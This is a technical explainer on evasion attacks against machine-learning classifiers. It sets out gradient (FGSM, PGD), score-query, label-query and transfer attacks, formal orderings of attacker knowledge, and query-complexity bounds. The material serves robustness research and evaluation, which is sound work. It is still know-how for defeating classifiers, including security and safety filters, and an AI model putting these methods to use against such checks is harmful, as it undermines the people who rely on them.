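# How much an attacker must know about a machine-learning model to fool it

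## What an attacker can know about a model

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. The attacker leaves the model as it is, unlike in a poisoning attack, which tampers with the model's training data. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example, and the perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and effective methods for finding them in neural networks to 2013. It still describes defence against them as a problem that needs more research.

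An attacker may have a complete copy of the model or may never have seen any of its outputs. We begin with the case where the attacker has all the information the attack requires.

### An attack written out in full

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier that was new at the time. They moved the pixel values of a photograph up or down by 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference. The network's answer went from "panda" to "gibbon", an example that later surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduce. The attack takes one step:

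$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, $x'$ is the adversarial example and $y$ is the correct label. The model's weights, $\theta$, are the numbers set during training. The loss $L$ is a function that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. In training, a developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. To force a particular wrong label $t$, the attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

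Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Take a linear model that multiplies $n$ inputs by $n$ weights of average size $m$ and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and images have many. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of attacked ones, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

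Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the size of each step, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes, such as those that move no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. If a step takes the image outside the allowed range, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves it to the nearest allowed point. The attacker usually starts from a random allowed point and may run the procedure several times. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better.

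### The training loss and the attack loss

The $L$ in both formulas is the attack loss, the function the attacker chooses to optimise when changing the input. It need not be the training loss, which is the function the developer minimised in training. Mądry and colleagues ask only for a suitable loss and give as an example cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Cross-entropy is also a very common training loss, which is one reason people confuse the two.

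Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested how much the choice matters. They compared seven attack losses on the same weights and found a factor of three in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy. Their preferred function for a target label $t$ was

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$ before it converts scores into probabilities. The function falls to zero once no other label outscores the target. Nothing in it refers to how anyone trained the model.

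PGD requires the model's weights and a loss function, which need not be the one the developer used. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know, compares PGD variants in a table. The variant that reuses the training loss requires the weights and one fact about training, while the variant with Carlini and Wagner's loss requires no knowledge of training. However, a badly chosen attack loss can make an attack fail even with full access to the model.

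### What there is to know, and how an attacker learns it

The learned weights are the most direct kind of knowledge. Some developers publish them for download; otherwise an attacker has to steal them. With a copy, the attacker can prepare and test adversarial examples offline, where the owner can hardly detect it, according to *Full AI Model Access*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

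Weights are of little use without the architecture, meaning the number, type and order of the network's layers and the functions its units compute. Attackers can often find published descriptions of it. A copy of the MITRE catalogue hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, lists journals, preprints and companies' technical blogs as places to look. Such descriptions have become harder to find for some large commercial models. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its report for Gemini 2.5 late. An attacker who finds nothing can still try a handful of common designs.

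An attacker may have the exact dataset a model was trained on, because it is public, or other examples from the same source, or only loosely related material. Someone attacking a spam filter can easily get similar examples, since anyone can collect spam and legitimate mail. Similar examples are harder to get for the largest models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades leading developers on disclosure, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

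People who work on images tend to forget the input features, because the features are the pixels. A malware detector, however, turns a file into a list of measurements, and an attacker who does not know which measurements it uses cannot tell what to change. Even knowing them may not be enough. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) studied detectors of malicious PDF files and noted that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from such a file, and that adding content may change several features at once.

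The training loss and method include the function the developer minimised, the procedure for minimising it, and any special treatment such as adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. An attacker can find these details in published papers and code or, if they aren't published, guess that the developer used a conventional method.

Query answers are the model's outputs for inputs the attacker sends. The service may return only a label (label-only access) or confidences as well (score access), and the confidences may cover every class or just the most likely few. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of Clarifai, whose models return scores for at most 200 classes. Some attackers get no answers at all, such as a malware author whose target runs inside another company. Others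 may own the hardware on which an encrypted model runs and can query it without limit. Access to one product can also help in attacking another, because many systems rely on the same underlying model, as MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* notes. An attacker can also get something resembling a private model's weights by using its answers as labels to train a working imitation, a method described in MITRE's *Extract AI Model*.

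Finally, the attacker may know about a defence, such as a filter that screens inputs before the model sees them. Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography dating from 1883, and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to machine learning. A defender may still keep some small thing secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, provided that the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out from queries. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Trained weights also seem a poor choice of secret, because replacing them means training again and queries leak information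 about them.

Carlini and colleagues state that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. This is true when each attacker uses the best attack available to them, but a particular attack with full access to the model may still do worse than one without it.

### Attack families by what they consume

Gradient attacks, such as the one-step attack and PGD, consume the weights, the architecture and an attack loss.

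A score-query attack does without the weights by measuring what a gradient attack would calculate. The attacker nudges one pixel value up by a small amount $h$, then down by $h$, and compares the resulting losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ picks out pixel value $i$, and the attacker computes $L$ from the returned scores. Done naively this is ruinous. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a single estimate of the full gradient costs more than half a million queries. Later methods probe random combinations of pixels, or drop the gradient and search at random, and Suya and colleagues report that untargeted attacks of this kind often succeed in fewer than 100 queries.

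An attacker who sees only the model's labels usually learns nothing from small changes to an image, because the label stays the same. A label-query attack therefore tends to start with an image that the model already misclassifies in the desired way, then move it towards the original while checking that the model still gives the wrong label. Carlini and colleagues say that the best-known example, the Boundary Attack, often finds changes about as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.

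A transfer attack doesn't require any answers from the target model. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, runs a gradient attack on it, and sends the result to the target. Both models often make the same mistake, but the attack is less reliable than one developed on the target itself. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

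Hybrid attacks combine a surrogate with queries to the target model. Some use the surrogate to find a promising starting point or to narrow the directions to try. Others retrain the surrogate on the target's answers so that it resembles the target more closely.

### How researchers came to describe the attacker

Biggio and colleagues listed most of these items in 2013: the training set, the features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model and feedback from the classifier. They tested only two attackers, one with perfect knowledge and one with limited knowledge, who knew the features and the type of classifier but not the weights or the training data. The second attacker gathered substitute data and trained a surrogate classifier on it, ideally using labels from the target.

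Two years later Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, ranked five adversaries, loosely, from strongest to weakest:

1. one who has the training data, the training method and the full network;
2. one who has the network, including its weights;
3. one who has data from the same distribution as the training data;
4. one who can submit inputs and see the outputs;
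5. one who has a collection of inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs.

Papernot and colleagues compared the fourth adversary to a codebreaker who can choose which messages to see encrypted, and the fifth to one who cannot choose. The list is useful, but it ranks attackers by the information they have rather than the information their attacks use. The first adversary ranks above the second because it also has the training data, but their own attack needs only the network, so the data doesn't help. It is also not obvious that having the training data should rank above being able to query the model.

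Later authors gave up the single ladder. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, described knowledge and control along four separate dimensions: features, algorithms, instances (the training examples) and leverage (which features the attacker can alter). Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, wrote the attacker's knowledge as a tuple,

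$$\kappa = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, \mathbf{w})$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ for the features, $f$ for the learning algorithm together with its training loss, and $\mathbf{w}$ for the weights. A hat marks a substitute, so an attacker who knows the features and must improvise the rest has $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})$. The attack loss sits outside the tuple, as a separate function that the attacker maximises. The tuple has no place for query answers or for defences, however. Fenaux and Kerschbaum include both, and they order the items formally by which knowledge contains which.

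The older terms are still in use, and "black-box" causes the most trouble. The black-box attacker of Demontis and colleagues cannot query the target but knows its features and can collect similar data. NIST's black-box attacker may be able to query the target but knows nothing else about it. Carlini and colleagues allow the term to cover access to the training data. Suya and colleagues needed four dimensions to sort 164 published black-box attacks: whether the attacker can query interactively, how much information each answer contains, how closely the attacker's own data match the target's, and how much data the attacker has. They treated ready-made surrogates as a further complication. The term therefore covers both an attacker with the target's training set but no queries and one with 100,000 queries but no data. Each knows something the other doesn't, so comparing their results reveals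 little about the value of "black-box access".

The meaning of "white-box" also varies. NIST's general definition includes knowledge of the training data, while its account of white-box evasion requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. One workable convention is to call attackers "white-box" if they know the weights, "black-box" if they see at most inputs and outputs, and "grey-box" if they know some other part of the system.

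### Counting successes

Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change each input, since a large enough change will defeat any classifier. Readers also need to know the model's ordinary error rate. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attacker who will accept any wrong label succeeds on the other 20% of inputs without changing them.

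Counting errors the model already made can substantially inflate an attack's success rate. Fenaux and Kerschbaum cite a gradient attack called ACG on a defended model for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. The attack's success rate was 69.58%, but the model misclassified 37.44% of the images before the attack, so the attack added about 32 percentage points. Some authors count only images that the model first classifies correctly, which would make the success rate roughly 51%, assuming that the attack left the existing errors in place. A reader comparing papers that use different conventions can therefore mistake a difference in counting for a difference between attacks.

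Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a score equal to the square of the success rate minus the square of the ordinary error rate, which gives 0.344 here. This gives lower scores to attacks on models that were already failing. But because of the squaring, a rise from 10% to 40% scores 0.15, while an equal rise from 40% to 70% scores 0.33. The plain difference between the two rates, reported alongside both, is easier to interpret.

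## Proofs about which knowledge includes which

An attacker who has a model's weights can run the model and see its answers, so knowing the weights includes knowing the answers. For some other pairs, neither kind of knowledge includes the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum worked out which kinds include which, and their orderings can be used to tell when two attackers differ only in how much they know.

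### Knowledge as an oracle

Fenaux and Kerschbaum represent each kind of knowledge as an oracle, an imaginary machine that takes an image $x$ from the attacker and returns it with some information. The weight oracle returns the same weights $\theta$ for every image. The score oracle returns the model's scores for $x$ and may track how many queries the attacker has left.

One oracle dominates another if an attacker can compute the second oracle's output from the first's. In symbols, $O_2 \sqsubset O_1$ if there is a function $f$ such that $f(O_1(x)) = O_2(x)$ for every image $x$. The function must run in probabilistic polynomial time, which means it may use random numbers but its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of its input's size. This excludes calculations that are possible only in principle, such as trying every key of a strong cipher.

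A separate rule covers attackers who don't know something, such as the architecture, but have a list of candidates that includes it. Knowing the right entry dominates having the list, and a shorter list dominates a longer one that includes all its entries. The rule doesn't make sense for collections of examples such as training data, where, applied literally, it would rank an attacker with 100 of the training images above one with all 50,000. The proofs never compare collections this way, so the flaw doesn't affect them.

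If neither of two oracles dominates the other, an attacker with access to both has a combined oracle that returns both outputs.

### Orderings within each category

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort knowledge into four categories (model, data, training and defence) and draw a Hasse diagram for each, in which lines lead up from each item to the items that include it.

The weights are at the top of the model diagram because an attacker who has them can rebuild the network, read off its architecture and compute its scores for any image. For most models, the attacker can't determine the weights from the architecture and scores, because infinitely many sets of weights can fit any finite number of scores. Linear models are an exception because each score gives the attacker one linear equation, and enough equations determine the weights.

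Scores dominate labels, because the label is simply the class with the highest score. To see why labels do not dominate scores, imagine two models that differ on a single photograph. One gives "panda" 0.6 and "gibbon" 0.4, while the other gives 0.9 and 0.1. Both return the label "panda", so an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell the models apart. Together these results give a chain:

$$\text{labels} \sqsubset \text{scores} \sqsubset \text{weights}$$

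The chain also holds when the target limits queries, since an attacker with the weights can observe the same limit when running the copy.

The three basic items in the data diagram are the training data, other examples from the same source, and examples from elsewhere. None of them includes another. Even the exact training set does not formally include other examples from the same source, because nobody can calculate those examples from it. The only ordering comes from combinations, since having two kinds of data includes having either one.

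The training diagram has the complete training procedure at the top and partial facts, such as the developer's use of cross-entropy, below it. Each fact narrows the list of procedures the developer might have used, so knowing the loss and the optimiser dominates knowing the loss alone. Knowing only the loss cannot be ranked against knowing only the optimiser.

The levels of knowledge about a defence form a chain, in which each level includes the next. An attacker may know the defence and its parameters, the defence and some candidate parameters, or only a list of defences that the developer might be using.

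These orderings miss some cases in which two items together reveal a third. An attacker with the training data and the complete training procedure, including the random seed, could repeat the training and obtain the weights. The definition does not treat the weights as part of what this attacker knows, because it requires each item of the lesser knowledge to follow from a single item of the greater.

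### Why white-box, grey-box and black-box do not form a ladder

Each diagram stays within one category, but the definition also applies across categories, for example to label-only access and the training data. Suppose a developer builds a spam filter that uses one measurement per message and puts the threshold halfway between the highest legitimate message and the lowest spam message. Legitimate messages at 1 and 3 and spam at 5 and 9 give a threshold of 4, as do legitimate messages at 2 and 3 and spam at 5 and 7. The two filters label every possible message identically, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell which training set the developer used, however many labels they collect.

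The training data do not determine the labels either. Another developer could use the same messages but set the threshold at 4.5, and the two filters would label a message at 4.2 differently. Therefore, neither kind of knowledge includes the other.

Each attacker has a position in each of the four diagrams. We can be sure that one attacker knows everything another knows only if the first is at or above the second's position in all four. Counting "nothing" as a position, there are ten positions for model knowledge, eight for data and four for defences. Even if attackers know either everything or nothing about training, this makes 640 combinations. Researchers use three terms to describe them.

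Attackers can be only partly ranked by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker can learn from queries alone, but many attackers described as black-box have more than queries. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, one black-box attack came from a separately trained copy of the target network. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list the training data and the complete training procedure among the things it used. The white-box attacks did not use the training data, so the comparison was between different kinds of knowledge, not just different amounts.

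The proofs also concern exact recovery, whereas an evasion attacker may need only an approximation. *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks whose results help with other attacks. Model extraction uses a target's outputs to build a surrogate or estimate the target's architecture, and other methods use a model's outputs to identify or reconstruct training records. An attacker searching for an adversarial example usually throws away the outputs from failed queries, which another attacker could buy to train a surrogate. Two attackers whose knowledge cannot be ranked may therefore end up in similar positions.

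### The attack game and its score

Fenaux and Kerschbaum define success through a game:

1. The defender trains a model.
2. The attacker receives the oracles and, in the usual case, a starting image with its correct label.
3. The attacker generates altered images until one passes the attacker's version of a detector. The detector represents whatever would expose the change. With an ordinary perturbation budget, it just checks whether any pixel has moved too far.
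4. The defender applies the real detector, and the attacker loses if it flags the image.
5. Otherwise the model classifies the image. The attacker wins if the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the label the attacker wanted.

An attacker who only partly knows the limits may have a detector that differs from the real one and lose at step 4. The average result over many rounds is the attack success rate, $a$, and playing with unaltered images gives the ordinary error rate, $b$. The score already described, the difference of their squares, can also be written as a product:

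$$a^2 - b^2 = (a-b)(a+b)$$

The score is negative if the model misclassifies altered images less often than unaltered ones. It favours attacks on models that were already poor, because it multiplies the increase in the error rate by the sum of the error rates before and after the attack. An attack that raises the error rate from 0% to 60% scores 0.36, and so does one that raises it from 45% to 75%, although the second adds half as many errors.

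### Why extra information cannot hurt an ideal attacker

The result of the game depends on the attack algorithm as well as on the attacker's knowledge. To isolate the value of some knowledge $K$, we can give the attacker the best possible algorithm for using it:

$$V(K) = \max_A \Pr[\text{algorithm } A \text{ wins with knowledge } K]$$

Suppose $K$ includes lesser knowledge $K'$, so the attacker can calculate $K' = f(K)$. The attacker can then run any algorithm designed for $K'$ on $f(K)$ and win exactly as often. The best algorithm for $K$ is at least as good as this one, so $V(K) \geq V(K')$.

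For example, an attacker with the weights can run the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, on a private copy of the model. With the same starting image and random numbers, the attack produces the same adversarial example as it would against the real service, so the attacker is no worse off for having the weights.

Extra knowledge may also fail to help an attacker. In this game, the training data affect the result only through the trained model. An ideal attacker who has the weights and knows the detector and any other defence could test every permitted image and send one that works, if one exists. Giving this attacker the training data would not raise the success rate, even though the weights do not include the data.

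This argument is a case of a theorem from statistics by David Blackwell about what he called experiments, which are observations whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example with two equally likely states. One signal is right 80% of the time and another 60%. Someone with the better signal can imitate the worse one by reversing it at random one time in three, since $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.2 = 0.6$. Adding randomness to the 60% signal can't turn it into the 80% one. Economists call the degraded signal a garbling of the better one, and in this sense labels are a garbling of scores.

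Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that if one experiment can imitate another in this way, it allows decisions at least as good, whatever the decision maker's goal. He proved the converse, that an experiment at least as good for every goal can imitate the other, only for two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

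*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) describes the theorem's converse, under which one source ranks above another only if every decision maker prefers it. Since labels and training data cannot be ranked, each must be more useful for some purpose, though that purpose need not be evasion. For example, someone who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular person's photograph would prefer the training data. For evasion alone, one of the two might always be better, but the theorem does not determine which.

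### The conditions

The ideal attacker has unlimited computing power and tests every permitted image, which no real attacker could do. An image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values. If each may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are about $10^{3780}$ images to try. Real attackers have to search, and how well they search depends on the form of their information as well as its content.

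*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives an extreme example of how computational limits affect the value of information. One agent receives a random string of bits, and another receives the same string scrambled by a one-way permutation. One-way permutations are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers assume without proof that they exist. Each agent must say whether a randomly chosen subset of the original bits contains an odd number of ones. In Blackwell's terms the two strings are equally informative, because an agent with unlimited time could undo the scrambling. But an agent limited to polynomial time can answer easily from the original string and does almost no better than chance from the scrambled one.

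*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for the observer's computational limits. Under this measure, computation can create information, which is impossible under the standard one. The new measure fits the attacker's situation better, because a large file of weights may in principle determine which images will fool a model and still give the attacker little practical help in finding one.

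An attacker with limited computing power can still ignore information, however. Someone who has the weights can carry out a label-only attack with only enough computing power to run the model. Computing limits therefore weaken the claim that the weights make training data useless more than the claim that having the weights cannot hurt. They weaken the second claim mainly when attackers use all their computing power on a gradient attack that fails and have none left to try another method.

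The guarantee also requires the attacker to make the best use of the information. Blackwell's decision maker knows how reliable each signal is and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that, among rules that distort beliefs in a systematic way, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and strictly more information always helps with some decision.

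Standard attack programs don't update beliefs, but they can fail in a comparable way. PGD follows the gradient even where it gives no useful direction. An attacker could avoid this loss by running both a gradient attack and a label-only attack on a private copy of the model and sending whichever result works. If the two attacks succeed on 40% and 55% of images separately, running both succeeds on at least 55%. The theorem does not cover false information that the attacker believes, such as an outdated description of the architecture.

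Finally, the defender must not react to what the attacker knows. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe a card game in which information makes both players worse off. Player 1 guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then Player 2 guesses. Each receives \$2 if their guesses match; otherwise, the one who is right receives \$6 and the other nothing. When neither knows the colour, Player 2 does best to contradict Player 1, and each wins \$3 on average. When both know it, both guess correctly and receive \$2 each. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, note that seeing an opponent's move can hurt a player in games where moving first is an advantage.

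This condition is unnecessary in a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that more information cannot hurt a player in such a game, even when the opponent responds as well as possible. The attack game is of this kind if the defender cares only about stopping attacks. Real developers also care about running costs and accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the guarantee may fail for them. This matters when they decide whether to disclose a defence.

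### When a better-informed attack does worse

In most laboratory tests the researchers fix the model and any defence before the attack begins, so the defender cannot react. If a better-informed attack still does worse, the algorithm may have used its information badly or run out of computing time. Otherwise the comparison is flawed, perhaps because the other attacker knew something that the supposedly better-informed one did not, or because the researchers used different perturbation budgets or ways of counting success for the two attacks. The guarantee also concerns averages, so with few test images a small difference may be luck.

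Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this reasoning into a test for defences. They describe black-box access as a strict subset of white-box access, so a black-box attack that beats a white-box one suggests that the defence has made the gradients useless and that a better white-box attack exists. The inference is sound if the black-box attacker can only query the model. It is weaker if the attacker trained a surrogate on the target's own training data, because the paper's definition of white-box access covers the architecture, the weights and the defence but does not mention the data.

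## Proofs about what queries and surrogate models can replace

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute its scores, and one who has the scores can determine its labels, but this ordering does not show how much an attacker loses by not having the weights. An attacker without them can query the target, or can attack a surrogate model and hope the attack also works on the target. For simple models, researchers have proved how close each method can come to the best attack with full knowledge.

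### Recovering a gradient from scores

A score-query attack estimates each part of the gradient from two losses, one with a pixel value moved up by $h$ and one with it moved down. Taylor's formula, which approximates a smooth function near a point, shows how accurate the estimate is. If $L'$, $L''$ and $L'''$ are the first three derivatives of the loss with respect to pixel value $i$, then

$$L(x \pm h e_i) \approx L(x) \pm hL' + \tfrac{h^2}{2}L'' \pm \tfrac{h^3}{6}L'''$$

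Subtracting one loss from the other removes $L(x)$ and the term with $L''$. Dividing by $2h$ then leaves $L'$ plus an error of about $h^2L'''/6$, so halving $h$ cuts the error to a quarter. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes a version in which the attacker compares each nudged image with the original, which takes about half as many queries but leaves an error proportional to $h$.

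Many image classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. At two queries per value, estimating one gradient takes 301,056 queries, so a PGD attack with 100 steps needs about 30 million. An attacker with the weights gets each gradient from a single backward pass.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these queries by updating the image without first estimating the full gradient. It picks a pixel value at random, uses two queries to estimate how to change it, and updates it immediately. For large images, it first searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 values, and enlarges it to cover the image. The estimates can be rough, since even the one-step attack with the exact gradient uses only the gradient's signs.

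They also had to deal with the attack loss. Carlini and Wagner's function uses the model's raw scores $Z$, whereas a service usually returns probabilities $F$. The network computes each probability as $F_i = e^{Z_i}/\sum_k e^{Z_k}$, and the sum is the same for every label, so

$$\log F_i - \log F_t = Z_i - Z_t$$

If a service returns precise probabilities for every label, an attacker can take their logarithms and calculate the same attack loss as someone with the weights. If the service also sets no limit on queries, an attacker without the weights needs more time but loses very little accuracy. Rounding the probabilities can spoil the attacker's gradient estimate. Chen and colleagues changed the input by only $h = 0.0001$, and the effect of a change that small may not show up in a rounded score.

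### How many queries any attacker needs

The query counts so far are for particular methods, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for a minimum that holds for every method. In their setting, the target model returns one of two labels, and the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a rule for changing every possible input.

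Let $AR(f,\epsilon)$ be the largest share of inputs that an attacker could get misclassified by moving each one a distance of at most $\epsilon$, given complete knowledge of the classifier $f$. Let $AR(f,p)$ be the share that a particular rule $p$ achieves. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can find a rule satisfying

$$AR(f,p) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}AR(f,\epsilon)$$

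for at least 99% of the training sets that the developer might have drawn. If full knowledge would let the attacker spoil 60% of inputs, for example, the rule has to spoil 30%.

Głuch and Urbanke's main bound comes from counting. With $q$ yes-or-no questions, an attacker can receive at most $2^q$ different sequences of answers and so can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. Suppose that no single rule is good enough against more than a fraction $P$ of the classifiers that training might have produced. All the rules together then cover at most a fraction $2^qP$. If the attacker may fail with probability $\kappa$, they have to cover at least $1-\kappa$, which gives

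$$q \geq \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{P}$$

If the best single rule works against one classifier in a million and $\kappa$ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe the bound in terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability. An attacker must make more queries when it is harder to guess where the classifier makes its errors. The same counting argument gives a weaker bound for score access. A 32-bit answer can distinguish as many cases as 32 yes-or-no answers, so the minimum would be 32 times smaller.

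The bound is high for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke placed two classes on parallel lines of length $m$, drew $2m$ training points at random, and let the attacker move inputs by a tenth of the distance between the lines. The classifier makes mistakes where one line has a gap in its training points. An attacker who finds a gap at one end learns almost nothing about the other end, so the attacker has to search the whole length. They proved the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to $m$. Their proof replaces the half in the definition with some fraction $1-\lambda$ that depends on the distance between the lines, and they only conjecture that the result extends to more dimensions.

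A developer could use the same data to train a classifier that separates the classes with a straight line. The attacker can then find two points on that line by binary search, with a number of queries that doesn't grow with $m$. So whether a larger training set makes the attack harder depends on which learning algorithm the developer chooses.

Głuch and Urbanke also studied quadratic networks, which have one hidden layer that squares its inputs. The task is to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid. They argue that an attacker needs at least on the order of $d$ queries, but their proof covers only a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere. They conjecture that a real network is at least as hard to attack. Describing an ellipsoid takes about $d^2$ numbers, so they expect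 about $d^2$ queries to be enough.

In some cases a more accurate model takes more queries to attack. If $\delta$ is the ordinary error rate and $\eta$ is the share of inputs open to attack, the minimum is

$$\log\frac{\eta}{3C\delta}$$

where $C$ is larger if different training sets lead to errors in the same places. Głuch and Urbanke cite an experiment with a quadratic network in 500 dimensions whose estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$, although an attacker could fool it on half of all inputs. With $C = 1$, these figures give a minimum of about 64 queries. This is a weak guarantee, since hardly any service would notice 64 queries.

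All these minimums depend on the attacker not knowing the training data. Głuch and Urbanke point out that if the learning algorithm is deterministic, an attacker with the data can repeat the training and needs no queries. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, knowing the training set therefore replaces a number of queries proportional to the set's size. If training uses random numbers that the attacker doesn't know, the attacker may still need queries to find out which model resulted.

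Checking whether a particular input is open to attack is a different problem, and it can be harder. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, considered models that divide the plane with a straight line. If the allowed changes form a diamond around the input, five queries are enough, one for the input and one for each corner. Any line that separates part of the diamond from the input also separates at least one corner from it. If the allowed changes form a disc, no finite number of queries is always enough, because the line may cut off a sliver that contains none of the points the attacker tried.

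A finite number of queries is enough for the disc if the attacker is allowed a small margin of error. For example, if errors that lie outside the disc by up to 1% of its radius also count, the attacker only needs to query the corners of a 23-sided polygon. But a margin doesn't always help. Ashtiani and colleagues give the example of very simple models that assign the label 1 to a single point and 0 everywhere else. No finite number of queries is guaranteed to find that point.

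### How much of the best attack a surrogate gives

A transfer attack has to get its information about the target's gradient from somewhere other than the target. For a linear model, the value of a surrogate can be calculated exactly. Let the attack loss be $w \cdot x$ plus a constant, so that its gradient is $w$ everywhere, and let the attacker move the input a distance of at most $\epsilon$. A step $\delta$ raises the loss by $w \cdot \delta$. The best step goes in the direction of $w$ and raises the loss by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$. An attacker whose surrogate has the gradient $\hat{w}$ takes the step $\epsilon\hat{w}/\lVert\hat{w}\rVert$ instead. As a fraction of the best possible rise, this achieves

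$$\frac{\epsilon\, w\cdot\hat{w}/\lVert\hat{w}\rVert}{\epsilon\lVert w\rVert} = \frac{w\cdot\hat{w}}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\hat{w}\rVert} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients.

If a target has weights $(3,4)$ and a surrogate has weights $(4,3)$, both weight vectors have length 5, and the surrogate's step is $\epsilon(0.8, 0.6)$. This step raises the target's loss by $4.8\epsilon$, compared with $5\epsilon$ for the best step. The ratio, 0.96, is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. With a surrogate of $(4,-3)$, the step is $\epsilon(0.8,-0.6)$, which uses the whole perturbation budget but changes the target's loss by $2.4\epsilon - 2.4\epsilon = 0$.

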